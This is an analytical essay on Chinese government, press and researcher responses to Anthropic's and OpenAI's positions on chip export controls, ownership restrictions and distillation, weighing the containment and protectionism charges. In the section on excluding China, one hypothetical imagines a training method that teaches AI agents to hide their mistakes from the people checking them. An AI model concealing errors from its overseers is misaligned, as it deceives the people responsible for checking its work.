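Many Chinese commentators said the restrictions served the US government's aim of staying ahead of China in technology, rather than the commercial interests of Anthropic and OpenAI. They call this aim *ezhi*, or "containment", a critical term for US policy that tries to hold back China's development. In this reading, the labs are either Washington's instruments or allies that want the same thing for their own reasons.

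Anthropic's ownership rule fits the containment reading better than the commercial one. The rule turns away paying customers, so it is hard to explain as protecting Anthropic's sales, but a company that wanted to keep its best models out of Chinese hands for America's sake would be expected to adopt it. The two readings can both be true. Liu Shaoshan, who argued that talk of danger raises AI companies' valuations, also told the Global Times that talk of a "China threat" serves American geopolitical competition, as People's Daily Online reported.

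### What the Foreign Ministry was answering

Chinese spokespeople rely on stock phrases, which newspapers often repeat without the reporter's question. Readers need to check that question to know whether a ministry was accusing the labs.

OpenAI sent its submission to the White House in mid-March 2025. At a Foreign Ministry briefing a few days later, Reuters asked about the US Commerce Department's ban on using DeepSeek on government devices. Mao Ning, a spokesperson, replied that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and tech issues", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on March 18, 2025* (2025). OpenAI did not come up at that briefing or, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on March 17, 2025* (2025), at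 the one the day before, though the ministry may have answered the submission directly elsewhere. Mao's remark does not count as an answer to OpenAI, because she was objecting to a government's rule for its own staff, while OpenAI wanted other countries to keep some Chinese models out of their data centers.

The first direct question about a lab came on September 5, 2025, when Agence France-Presse (AFP) asked about Anthropic's ownership rule. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025* (2025), Guo said he was "not familiar with the specifics". He added that China opposed politicizing trade and technology and using them "as a weapon and a tool". Guo used much the same language about a private company that Mao had used about a government department. The ministry may have seen little difference between the two,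 but Guo was probably just giving a standard line, since he said he didn't know the details.

The state broadcaster was no more accusatory. CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025) carried Guo's reply next to comments by Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China. Cook thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because the Chinese groups concerned were already choosing domestic AI. Anthropic itself gave more support to the containment reading. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that the company described the rule as a way to stop a US adversary from advancing in AI, which is how a government talks about a rival country.

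Within the month, the US Commerce Department also issued an ownership rule, which extended the restrictions on companies on its export blacklist, the "entity list", to any subsidiary at least 50 percent owned by a listed company. China's Commerce Ministry criticized the government's rule, rather than Anthropic's, as "overstretching" national security and abusing export controls, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025).

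Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have adopted similar rules about three weeks apart without coordinating. The US Treasury had used a 50 percent ownership test in its sanctions for years, and each could have copied it. The two rules also cover different companies. A Singapore firm that is 60 percent owned by an unlisted Shanghai company loses access to Claude under Anthropic's rule but isn't covered by the government's.

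### "Fearmongering" in Chinese and English

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked Guo about it. In the English version of Guo's answer, in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo seems to think the dangers of AI are exaggerated. The Chinese version is less clear. 吴 and 曹 (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* ("Foreign Ministry: spreading AI threat narratives is in nobody's interest"), quote Guo as objecting to people who "spread all kinds of threat narratives".

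The reporter had mentioned the call by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down, and then Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger US national security. The threat narrative Guo rejected could therefore have been about AI or about China, and he could have been rejecting only the claim about China. In the same sentence he named "confrontation and vicious competition", which fits a complaint about how Americans talk about China better than a denial that AI is dangerous. The news agency added the word "AI" in the Chinese headline. Guo did not name a company or a country, and did not say that the labs were acting for Washington.

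His wording was also mild for that month. The business news site 每经网's *外交部：人工智能的发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (2026) ("Foreign Ministry: AI development and governance need true multilateralism") links to a September 9 answer under the headline that China and the United States are both major AI powers and should cooperate more.

### The charge of hegemony

The Commerce Ministry used much stronger language on July 27, 2026, when it accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", in the translation used by AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). It was responding to a threat by senior US officials to investigate and sanction Chinese companies over distillation. In the Chinese text published by the ministry, 商务部 (2026), the spokesperson cited American businesses against their own government, saying that nearly 200 US start-ups had urged Washington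 not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The ministry would not have argued this way if it believed the whole American industry was an arm of the state.

The Commerce Ministry's next statement came on September 9, the day after the FBI and two other US agencies published their advisory on Chinese distillation. The ministry's spokesperson called the advisory further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly of computing power while suppressing competition, according to the Chinese-language report by Xinhua (新华社), *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). Stan presented nearly the same words as the ministry's verdict on Amodei's essay, but Amodei did not publish the essay until September 12. Stan took the remark from a Global Times article of September 14, which may have placed the older statement next to news of the essay. ABC News correctly linked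 the ministry's charge of monopoly to the advisory. The ministry seems to have made no separate statement about the essay. If so, Stan's complaint that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy has no basis.

The table lists the main statements with what prompted each of them.

| Date | Ministry | What prompted it | Main charge or message |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 18, 2025 | Foreign | US ban on DeepSeek on government devices | "Overstretching" national security, "politicizing" trade and technology |
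| September 5, 2025 | Foreign | Anthropic's ownership rule | "Politicizing" trade and technology |
| September 29, 2025 | Commerce | US government's ownership rule | "Overstretching" national security, abusing export controls |
| July 27, 2026 | Commerce | US officials' threats of sanctions | "AI hegemonism" |
| September 9, 2026 | Commerce | US advisory on distillation | Technological hegemony, monopoly |
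| September 14, 2026 | Foreign | Amodei's essay | "Fearmongering", confrontation |
| November 16, 2026 | Foreign | AI declaration by the US and nine other countries | No ideological lines or closed circles |
| December 8, 2026 | Foreign | Amodei's remarks on a global pause | Multilateral governance |

Only three of the eight statements respond to something a lab did or wrote, and those three are among the mildest. Both accusations of hegemony respond to the US government. Beijing accused Washington of containment, but these statements do not accuse Anthropic or OpenAI of carrying it out.

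The September 9 statement comes closest to this reading, but part of it reverses the roles and presents the government as working for the companies. The spokesperson said that by using its security agencies, Washington was tying the interests of individual companies and investors to national security. Some American AI companies were abusing their market position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements, the spokesperson said, and the advisory looked like an attempt to justify those terms. The spokesperson named no company, but Anthropic's ownership rule is an obvious candidate for the restrictions meant. Later in the statement, the spokesperson described the United States as using state power to protect its own monopoly in computing power and data, so that only America wins. The ministry did not say whether the companies' interests or the state's came first, and had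 little need to, since it blamed Washington in either case.

### The "Cold War playbook"

The accusation that Amodei himself was serving containment came from the press. On September 13, the day after his essay appeared, the Global Times published a short commentary calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Beijing Daily article with that headline is a copy that credits the Global Times at the end.

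The Chinese text opens by comparing Amodei's proposal to *fan neijuan*, "anti-involution", a popular slogan in China for ending competition that wears everyone out. The comparison would make a call to slow the AI race sound sensible to a Chinese reader. The writer then argues that the proposal looks different on a close reading, citing the ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, the crackdown on distillation and the measures against theft of model weights.

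The writer infers from these that Amodei's real purpose was to contain China's AI, preserve Washington's monopoly at the frontier of technology and shut China out of global AI governance. The Chinese text refers to a monopoly over rules, meaning that one side writes the rules for everyone. The English version quoted by The Straits Times has "regulatory monopolies" instead. The writer compares the plan to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI.

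The three provisions are not equally good evidence. A chip ban does hold back Chinese developers, as Amodei intended. But a company would have to protect its weights from thieves even if China had no AI industry, because they are its most valuable property. The writer also leaves out the parts of the essay that would restrain American labs, such as outside evaluators working inside them. Without those parts, nothing in the list would slow an American company, so the slowdown looks like a pretext.

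The claim about governance is the weakest. Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and the commentary admits this. It says he wanted to put a stranglehold on China first, widen the gap, and then seek conditional talks on slowing down together. This summary is hostile but fairly accurate, and it describes a plan to bargain with China from a position of strength, not to exclude it from governance altogether. The passages quoted by The Straits Times and ABC News omit the admission, so English-language readers saw a cruder argument than Chinese-language readers did.

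Amodei had, however, said himself that he wanted to slow China down, so the writer did not need to infer it. In a Global Times report carried by People's Daily Online, the telecom and technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's argument contradictory for asking China to cooperate while trying to cut off its access to chips, computing power and models. ABC News quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, who similarly asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power.

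### Why exclusion might make AI more dangerous

The Global Times writer also made a safety argument, warning that cutting China off from the world's AI industry and research would greatly raise the cost of trial and error and the risk of losing control of AI. The writer said a slowdown without China would be pointless because the country is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI.

The commentary doesn't explain how this would happen, but examples are easy to think of. Suppose a Chinese lab finds that a certain training method teaches AI agents to hide their mistakes from the people checking them. Without regular contact between Chinese and American researchers, an American lab that could have avoided the method may discover the problem only through an accident of its own. Chinese open-weight models also run on computers all over the world, so safety rules that apply only to American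 models would leave many systems uncovered.

This is a good argument against cutting off contact between researchers, but a weaker one against chip controls, because Washington can refuse to sell chips and still let its scientists exchange findings about failures. The commentary treats chip controls and cutting off contact as one policy. The controls would end contact only if Beijing refused to discuss safety while they remained, or if American officials came to see any exchange with Chinese labs as a leak. Neither seems far-fetched, but both are predictions about how governments will behave, and Amodei's essay didn't propose either.

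### From shared aims to coordination

Amodei and the US government clearly shared an aim. Xiang named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as an example of an official whose views Amodei reflected, and Amodei had himself cited Bessent. The mid-July headline of Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, paired Washington's harder line with the company's campaign for tighter export controls. Less than two weeks later, China's Commerce Ministry was responding to the threats of sanctions over distillation.

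The labs and the government probably also cooperated directly to some extent on distillation. The agencies' advisory described attempts to copy Claude and GPT, which the companies running those models were best placed to notice. But reporting such attempts to the government would not mean that the government controlled the labs. Amodei openly wanted more cooperation, and his essay called on companies and the government to work together on the restrictions.

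The stronger claim, that Anthropic was Washington's instrument, must be weighed against their conflict in 2026. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but a federal appeals court ruled against it two to one on September 25, less than two weeks after the "Cold War playbook" commentary, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. OpenAI had raised a similar worry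 about DeepSeek. In August, a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements.

The second conflict was about export controls, which Anthropic also wanted Washington to use against China. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

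These episodes make it hard to believe that Anthropic took its line on China from the administration, but they do not show that it was fully independent of the state. A Chinese critic could fairly say that a government able to pull a company's best models off the market has the kind of power over its labs that OpenAI warned about in China. The episodes also do not rule out an alliance on one issue, since people who disagree about autonomous weapons can still agree about chips. One could argue that a company in trouble with the Pentagon had more reason to be useful to the government on China. That might explain how loudly Anthropic spoke in July and September, but Amodei was already asking for chip controls in January 2025, well before either conflict.

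OpenAI would fit the role of Washington's partner better than Anthropic. It wrote its submission at the administration's invitation, joined Trump's Stargate project and held back GPT-5.6 when asked. Yet Anthropic, which had the worse relationship with the US government, drew most of the Chinese anger in 2026. The commentary's headline places Amodei with America's "tech right", a label that better fits some of his loudest critics in Silicon Valley.

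The Global Times would have had a stronger argument if it had left out Amodei's intentions. The controls give more time for safety only if American labs use their longer lead to slow down. Amodei can promise what Anthropic will do, but he can't decide for the other labs or the government. The Straits Times reported that President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down almost at once, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Even if Amodei is sincere, he could still end up serving containment, because the government could adopt the controls without the slowdown.

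### The replies of November and December

In November a reporter asked Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry whether an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. She replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面). Mao was talking about governments, but her objection applies equally to Amodei's plan for companies in democratic countries to coordinate among themselves first.

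On December 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao about Amodei's position on pausing AI, but did not mention Amodei's November essay. According to the financial news outlet Yicai, the reporter said Amodei opposed a pause by the American industry alone, but thought everyone should act if a pause could be truly global, verifiable and joined by China. The reporter then asked whether China would agree to slow AI down that way.

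"We have noted the remarks," Mao replied. She said that regulation should be carefully judged and that measures against losing control of AI needed timely improvement. She said China supported talks on AI safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums that would lead to a broadly agreed global framework. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause, and this time she did not mention threat narratives or confrontation.

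Amodei's offer leaves open what would happen to the chip controls. If they are only meant to buy time for safety work, a verified pause would remove much of the need for them. He might still want them as insurance, since a country with fewer chips would find it harder to cheat. He still defended the controls in his November essay, which suggests he would keep them at least until a pause was in place. Seeing whether he gave them up afterwards would be a good test of the containment reading, but Mao was not asked about the controls and did not raise them.

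## The argument that the restrictions would fail

Some Chinese critics argued that the restrictions could not work, whatever the motives behind them. They made this argument about the chip controls, bans on Chinese models and Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. The argument is weakest against the chip controls, the restriction the labs cared about most.

### An engineer's answer to Amodei

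A Chinese AI engineer wrote a widely shared reply to Amodei's January 2025 essay. The reply appears in full, without the engineer's name, in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a newsletter post by a policy analyst who belongs to several WeChat groups of engineers and investors.

The engineer thought any team with enough money and engineering skill could have matched DeepSeek's success in 2024 or 2025 by following a known route of cutting costs, then building larger models, then using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had pushed existing techniques to their limit, such as "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. It had not invented new mathematics or a new kind of AI.

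The engineer also argued that knowledge spreads whatever governments do. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT, but he said DeepSeek could have built R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any of OpenAI's data, because the research papers, the code and the working habits of good engineers are all public.

Finally, he argued that AI is closer to energy, semiconductors or cloud computing, where countries compete over infrastructure and export bans cannot decide the outcome, than to nuclear weapons, which one country can block another from getting. He wrote that the United States would not monopolize AI or lock China out. He conceded that the controls made it harder for Chinese teams to get the best chips and that "some breakthroughs may be delayed".

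Amodei agreed with the first step, since he too thought DeepSeek's costs were on trend. But he thought R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore make such gains at once. He expected this to change as labs raised their spending on that stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. R1 therefore fits both accounts, and the two men disagreed about whether chips would hold China back later.

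The second step doesn't help the engineer much on that question, because a lab that learns from a paper how to train a model still needs the machines to do it. Semiconductors are also an awkward example for him, because a few companies make all the most advanced ones, which is why the controls are possible. Amodei made his own comparison in January 2026, when he said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Neither analogy shows how much a shortage of chips slows a lab down.

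The concession about delay matters more than either analogy because Amodei expected the decisive systems in 2026 or 2027 and wanted the United States to be ahead when they came. A delay of a year or two would give him most of what he asked for. The engineer argues well against trying to keep China out permanently, but Amodei raised that only as a possibility, in case AI that improves AI turned a short lead into a lasting one. The engineer did not discuss whether this would happen, which is the main point of disagreement.

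### Banning what people can download

In March 2025, when the US Commerce Department's device ban was in the news, Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University, called a ban on an open-source model "more symbolic than practical" and a complete ban nearly impossible (Global Times, *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban*, 2025). He said developers everywhere were already building on DeepSeek and asked whether Washington would ban everything they had built. He thought attempts to suppress such technology might even backfire.

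Li is right about the weights, because a programmer who had already downloaded R1 could keep running it undetected if Washington outlawed it. His argument is weaker against the ban he was asked about, since a department can easily block DeepSeek's app on its own phones. OpenAI's proposal would be harder to enforce than the app ban but easier than a ban on the weights. It was aimed at data centers that depend on American technology, which Washington could withhold from operators who ignored the rule. Even then, Li's question about derived models would be hard to answer. If a German company trains DeepSeek's weights further and releases the result under its own name, someone has to decide whether it still counts as Chinese. By September 2026 Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

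In their September 2025 column in Science and Technology Daily, Liang and Hu applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's ownership rule. They argued that serious Chinese companies would not stake their future on American AI anyway, since DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen were doing well and "technological self-reliance" had become a settled idea. Their evidence that the ban would help Chinese AI was a Reddit thread in which one commenter compared the ban to the chip sanctions, which had "only spurred China to innovate around chips". They also argued that Anthropic itself would lose customers and experience.

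A Reddit thread is weak evidence, but the argument that restrictions would fail is plausible for models. A firm that loses Claude can switch to Qwen the same afternoon, and Alibaba then benefits from the firm's fees and complaints. The argument is weaker for chips, because a firm can't replace a lost shipment of H100s that quickly.

The rule has another weakness that Liang and Hu do not mention. It was partly meant to stop distillation, but a new clause in the terms of service will not deter people who already use fake accounts, and the customers most likely to leave are the honest ones.

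### Smuggled chips and controls that "work"

Amodei's January 2025 essay can look self-contradictory because he wrote that the controls were working but also thought some of DeepSeek's chips had very likely been smuggled.

Amodei answered by pointing to DeepSeek's mix of chips. Only the H100s would have had to be smuggled, he argued, since the H800 had once been legal to buy and the H20 still was. He reasoned that if the controls were easy to evade, DeepSeek would have owned only top-of-the-line H100s. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

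This removes the contradiction, because controls can reduce the flow of chips without stopping it completely. But it is weaker evidence that the controls were working. A company that can legally buy H20s has less reason to risk smuggling, so the mixture doesn't show how many H100s DeepSeek could have smuggled if it had needed to. Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than the American labs, which implies that the controls had hardly held it back by January 2025. He expected the gap to "grow greatly" with the next generation of computing clusters, so his case rested mostly on a forecast.

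Anthropic and Nvidia quarreled publicly over chip smuggling that spring. On April 30, 2025, Anthropic published a blog post asking for stricter controls and more money for enforcement. The post described smuggling operations worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as TechPowerUp (2025) reported, and mentioned chips hidden in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed with live lobsters. Nvidia responded to CNBC on May 1, accusing Anthropic of telling "tall tales," according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*, though Liang and Hu place the whole exchange in April. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*, so an American company made the protectionism charge before most of the Chinese press did.

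The smuggling tales were true, and TechSpot traced them to two cases. In one, a woman was caught entering China with 202 Intel processors under a fake belly. In the other, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 with 70 graphics cards and 617 pounds of lobsters. But Intel's processors are not the kind of chip used to train frontier models, and 70 graphics cards would make no difference to a company like DeepSeek. Nvidia had a point when it said that large, heavy servers are not smuggled this way.

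The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is much better evidence of smuggling on a scale that matters. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, the same month as the "tall tales" reply. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. As of late November 2026, the US criminal investigation was still open, and the Justice Department had not accused Nvidia of any wrongdoing.

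Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimated that rented overseas chips could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. That would be a far larger gap in the controls than the reported smuggling of chips alongside live lobsters.

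### How far behind Chinese models are

The engineer was right that China would not be locked out. How close Chinese models have come depends on the measure.

The 2.7 percent figure that the Global Times cited comes from Stanford's AI Index, which called the gap between US and Chinese AI "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent.

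Other researchers measure the gap in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a public closed model matched each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed. The best closed model on that date scored 368, so Kimi was about three months behind in time and 8 percent behind in score.

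The research group Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025. The US government's standards agency, NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 on nine benchmarks, including two whose questions developers could not have seen in advance. Mozilla looked at the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Some of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

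| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models by length of task, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

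The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so I trust the longer lags more.

Gaps in individual skills can be much wider. In July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

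These figures don't measure the effect of the controls. Washington introduced the controls in October 2022, so they were in force for nearly the whole record, and nobody can say how good Chinese models would have been without them. The lag may also have other causes. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026), and that money can pay for engineers and data as well as chips.

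### A gap in scores and a gap in chips

A lab can score close to a rival while having much less computing power. Amodei guessed that better techniques cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. If every lab learns the techniques at the same time and budgets stay fixed, a lab with a quarter of its rival's computing power reaches each level one year late. By the same arithmetic, a three-month lag means the rival has about 1.4 times as much computing power, and an eight-month lag means it has about 2.5 times as much.

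The gap in chip production looks far bigger than that. The estimate Anthropic cited in its 2028 paper put Huawei's computing capacity in 2026 at 4 percent of Nvidia's, which would mean a lag of more than two years. The comparison is rough, since Nvidia supplies the whole world and American labs use many of their chips to serve customers. Still, Chinese labs have made up much of the difference. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, while Chinese writers credit good engineering and shared research. These figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

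Chips also matter after training because they limit how many copies of a model a country can run, which benchmarks do not measure. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the chips, that country can run about ten times as many copies. Amodei's main worry is AI that does AI research, where the number of copies could matter as much as the quality of each one.

Chinese companies say they are short of chips. When Washington restricted overseas rentals in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, Chan reported. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its overseas data center plans. Companies have some reason to exaggerate a problem they can blame on Washington, but executives also have good reason not to alarm shareholders,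 so I find these statements fairly convincing.

Chinese chips are partly replacing the restricted US ones. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, although the company admitted that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of the Chinese market. Huawei's products still trail Nvidia's best, and its next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

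Market share is a poor guide to supply, however. Suppose China used to buy 100 units of computing power a year, 20 of them Chinese-made, and now buys 40, of which 36 are Chinese-made. Those who say the controls are failing could correctly point out that the domestic share has risen from 20 to 90 percent and domestic output has nearly doubled, while those who say the controls are working could correctly point out that the country is getting less than half as much computing power as before.

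### Policies that kept changing

Arguments about whether "the controls" failed usually treat them as one fixed policy. In 2026 Washington first loosened them and then tightened them again.

In January the Commerce Department began judging applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 was more powerful than any chip Nvidia could legally sell to China a year earlier. Amodei called the decision "crazy". *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that by May 11 the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. The official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200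 Exports to China*.

Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips. Sellers may ask for more than they expect to ship, but the request suggests strong demand, and sales on that scale would have given China the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to prevent it from getting. Actual sales were much smaller. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in its latest quarter, which is fewer than 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each.

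The policy changed again in November, as the Megaspeed affair became a scandal and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) explains that a data center abroad that uses American chips now needs a license to give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. By my calculation from Nvidia's published specifications, the limit equals about 760 H200s, too few to train a frontier model. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. The same week, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China even though it had permission. Treasury Secretary Bessent then said no further restrictions were needed.

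The policy Anthropic wanted, with no advanced chips sold, smuggled or rented, was never in force during the period the benchmarks cover. This weakens any claim that Chinese progress proves the policy useless. But defenders of the controls can't simply blame poor enforcement. If Washington approves hundreds of thousands of chips in one season and cuts off rentals in the next, that inconsistency is part of how the controls work in practice. The next year should be a better test if the November rule survives.

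### Can the restrictions both fail and do harm?

Chinese critics often say both that the restrictions will fail and that they do unjust harm. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", while analysts and industry leaders in China said that tighter controls would speed up the country's own chip industry. The two claims are usually compatible because they concern different periods. A shortage can set Tencent back a year and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in ten years. On the call where he said the rule set everyone back, Lau also predicted that all Chinese companies would come to rely on domestic chips, which were improving "very fast". The engineer had said much the same in early 2025.

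A writer cannot consistently say that the chip controls currently have no effect on Chinese AI and that they are severely holding it back. Liang and Hu avoid this contradiction because they are writing about access to Claude, which Chinese companies can replace more easily than Nvidia's chips.

The charge of protectionism depends on the restrictions harming Chinese labs, because a restriction protects Anthropic from DeepSeek only if it makes DeepSeek weaker or harder to buy from. The security case depends on the same harm, since Amodei also wanted Chinese labs to fall behind. Evidence that the controls hurt Tencent is therefore evidence that they work, but it doesn't help us determine why the US labs asked for them.

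The argument that the restrictions would fail is hard to reconcile with the charge of protectionism. If bans on American chips and models push Chinese companies to build their own, they create the competitors that a protectionist fears most. Both claims could still hold if the labs cared only about the next few years, while the shortage holds Chinese companies back, and not about the competition that would follow. That is possible for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was for much of 2026. The labs may also have expected those few years to be decisive, as Amodei had been saying since January 2025.

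## Chinese AI researchers' distrust of the US labs

Many of the Chinese engineers who argued about chip controls in early 2025 used Claude or ChatGPT and had respected the companies that made them. According to the Coinlive version of the early 2025 essay on Amodei's hostility, Claude had many fans among Chinese developers, and many of them said Anthropic had lost their respect overnight.

### "Picking sides"

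Geopolitechs recorded some of what engineers, product managers and investors told one another on WeChat in the days after Amodei's January essay. Many thought that he was not entirely wrong but had left out important facts, and that the essay was "a bit small-minded". One person told Amodei that blowing out someone else's candle would not make his own shine any brighter. A more bitter engineer said that Altman, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, were all calling for restrictions on Chinese AI, so the argument was now about politics and "picking sides". The engineer added that the idealistic pursuit of AI was long gone.

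The candle remark accuses Amodei of trying to win by holding others back instead of doing better work, which is more a professional complaint than a patriotic one. The engineer who spoke of picking sides seems to have thought of AI as a shared project that the Americans had now abandoned.

The groups also argued about distillation, and at least some members did not deny it. Someone cited a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that found high levels of distillation in most leading models, with Claude and Gemini among the exceptions. An intellectual property lawyer thought training only on another model's outputs would be hard to treat as copying under copyright law.

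The newsletter's author chose and translated these remarks and did not name any of the speakers. The remarks show that people who knew the field well were making this complaint within days of the essay, but not how many people shared it.

### "Adversarial nations" and Yao Shunyu

In September 2025, Anthropic's announcement of its ownership rule referred to "adversarial nations like China", a phrase that anyone who suspected the company of taking sides could quote. It named a country, where Anthropic could have named a government or a party. In January, Amodei had carefully distinguished DeepSeek's researchers from their government. Anthropic kept part of that distinction when it wrote that Chinese companies would struggle to resist state demands, regardless of "the personal preferences of the individuals" working there. But a Chinese researcher could take this to mean that nothing they believed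 or did would make their employer trustworthy.

The best-documented reaction from a researcher came from inside the company. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026). He left in September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind on September 29. (Tencent employs a different AI researcher called Yao Shunyu.)

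In a blog post soon afterwards, Yao attributed about 40 percent of his decision to leave to Anthropic's anti-China statements. He wrote that he "strongly disagree[d]" with them and singled out the one about adversarial nations. He believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with it too, but he saw no way to stay. He did not disclose most of the other 60 percent because it involved internal information.

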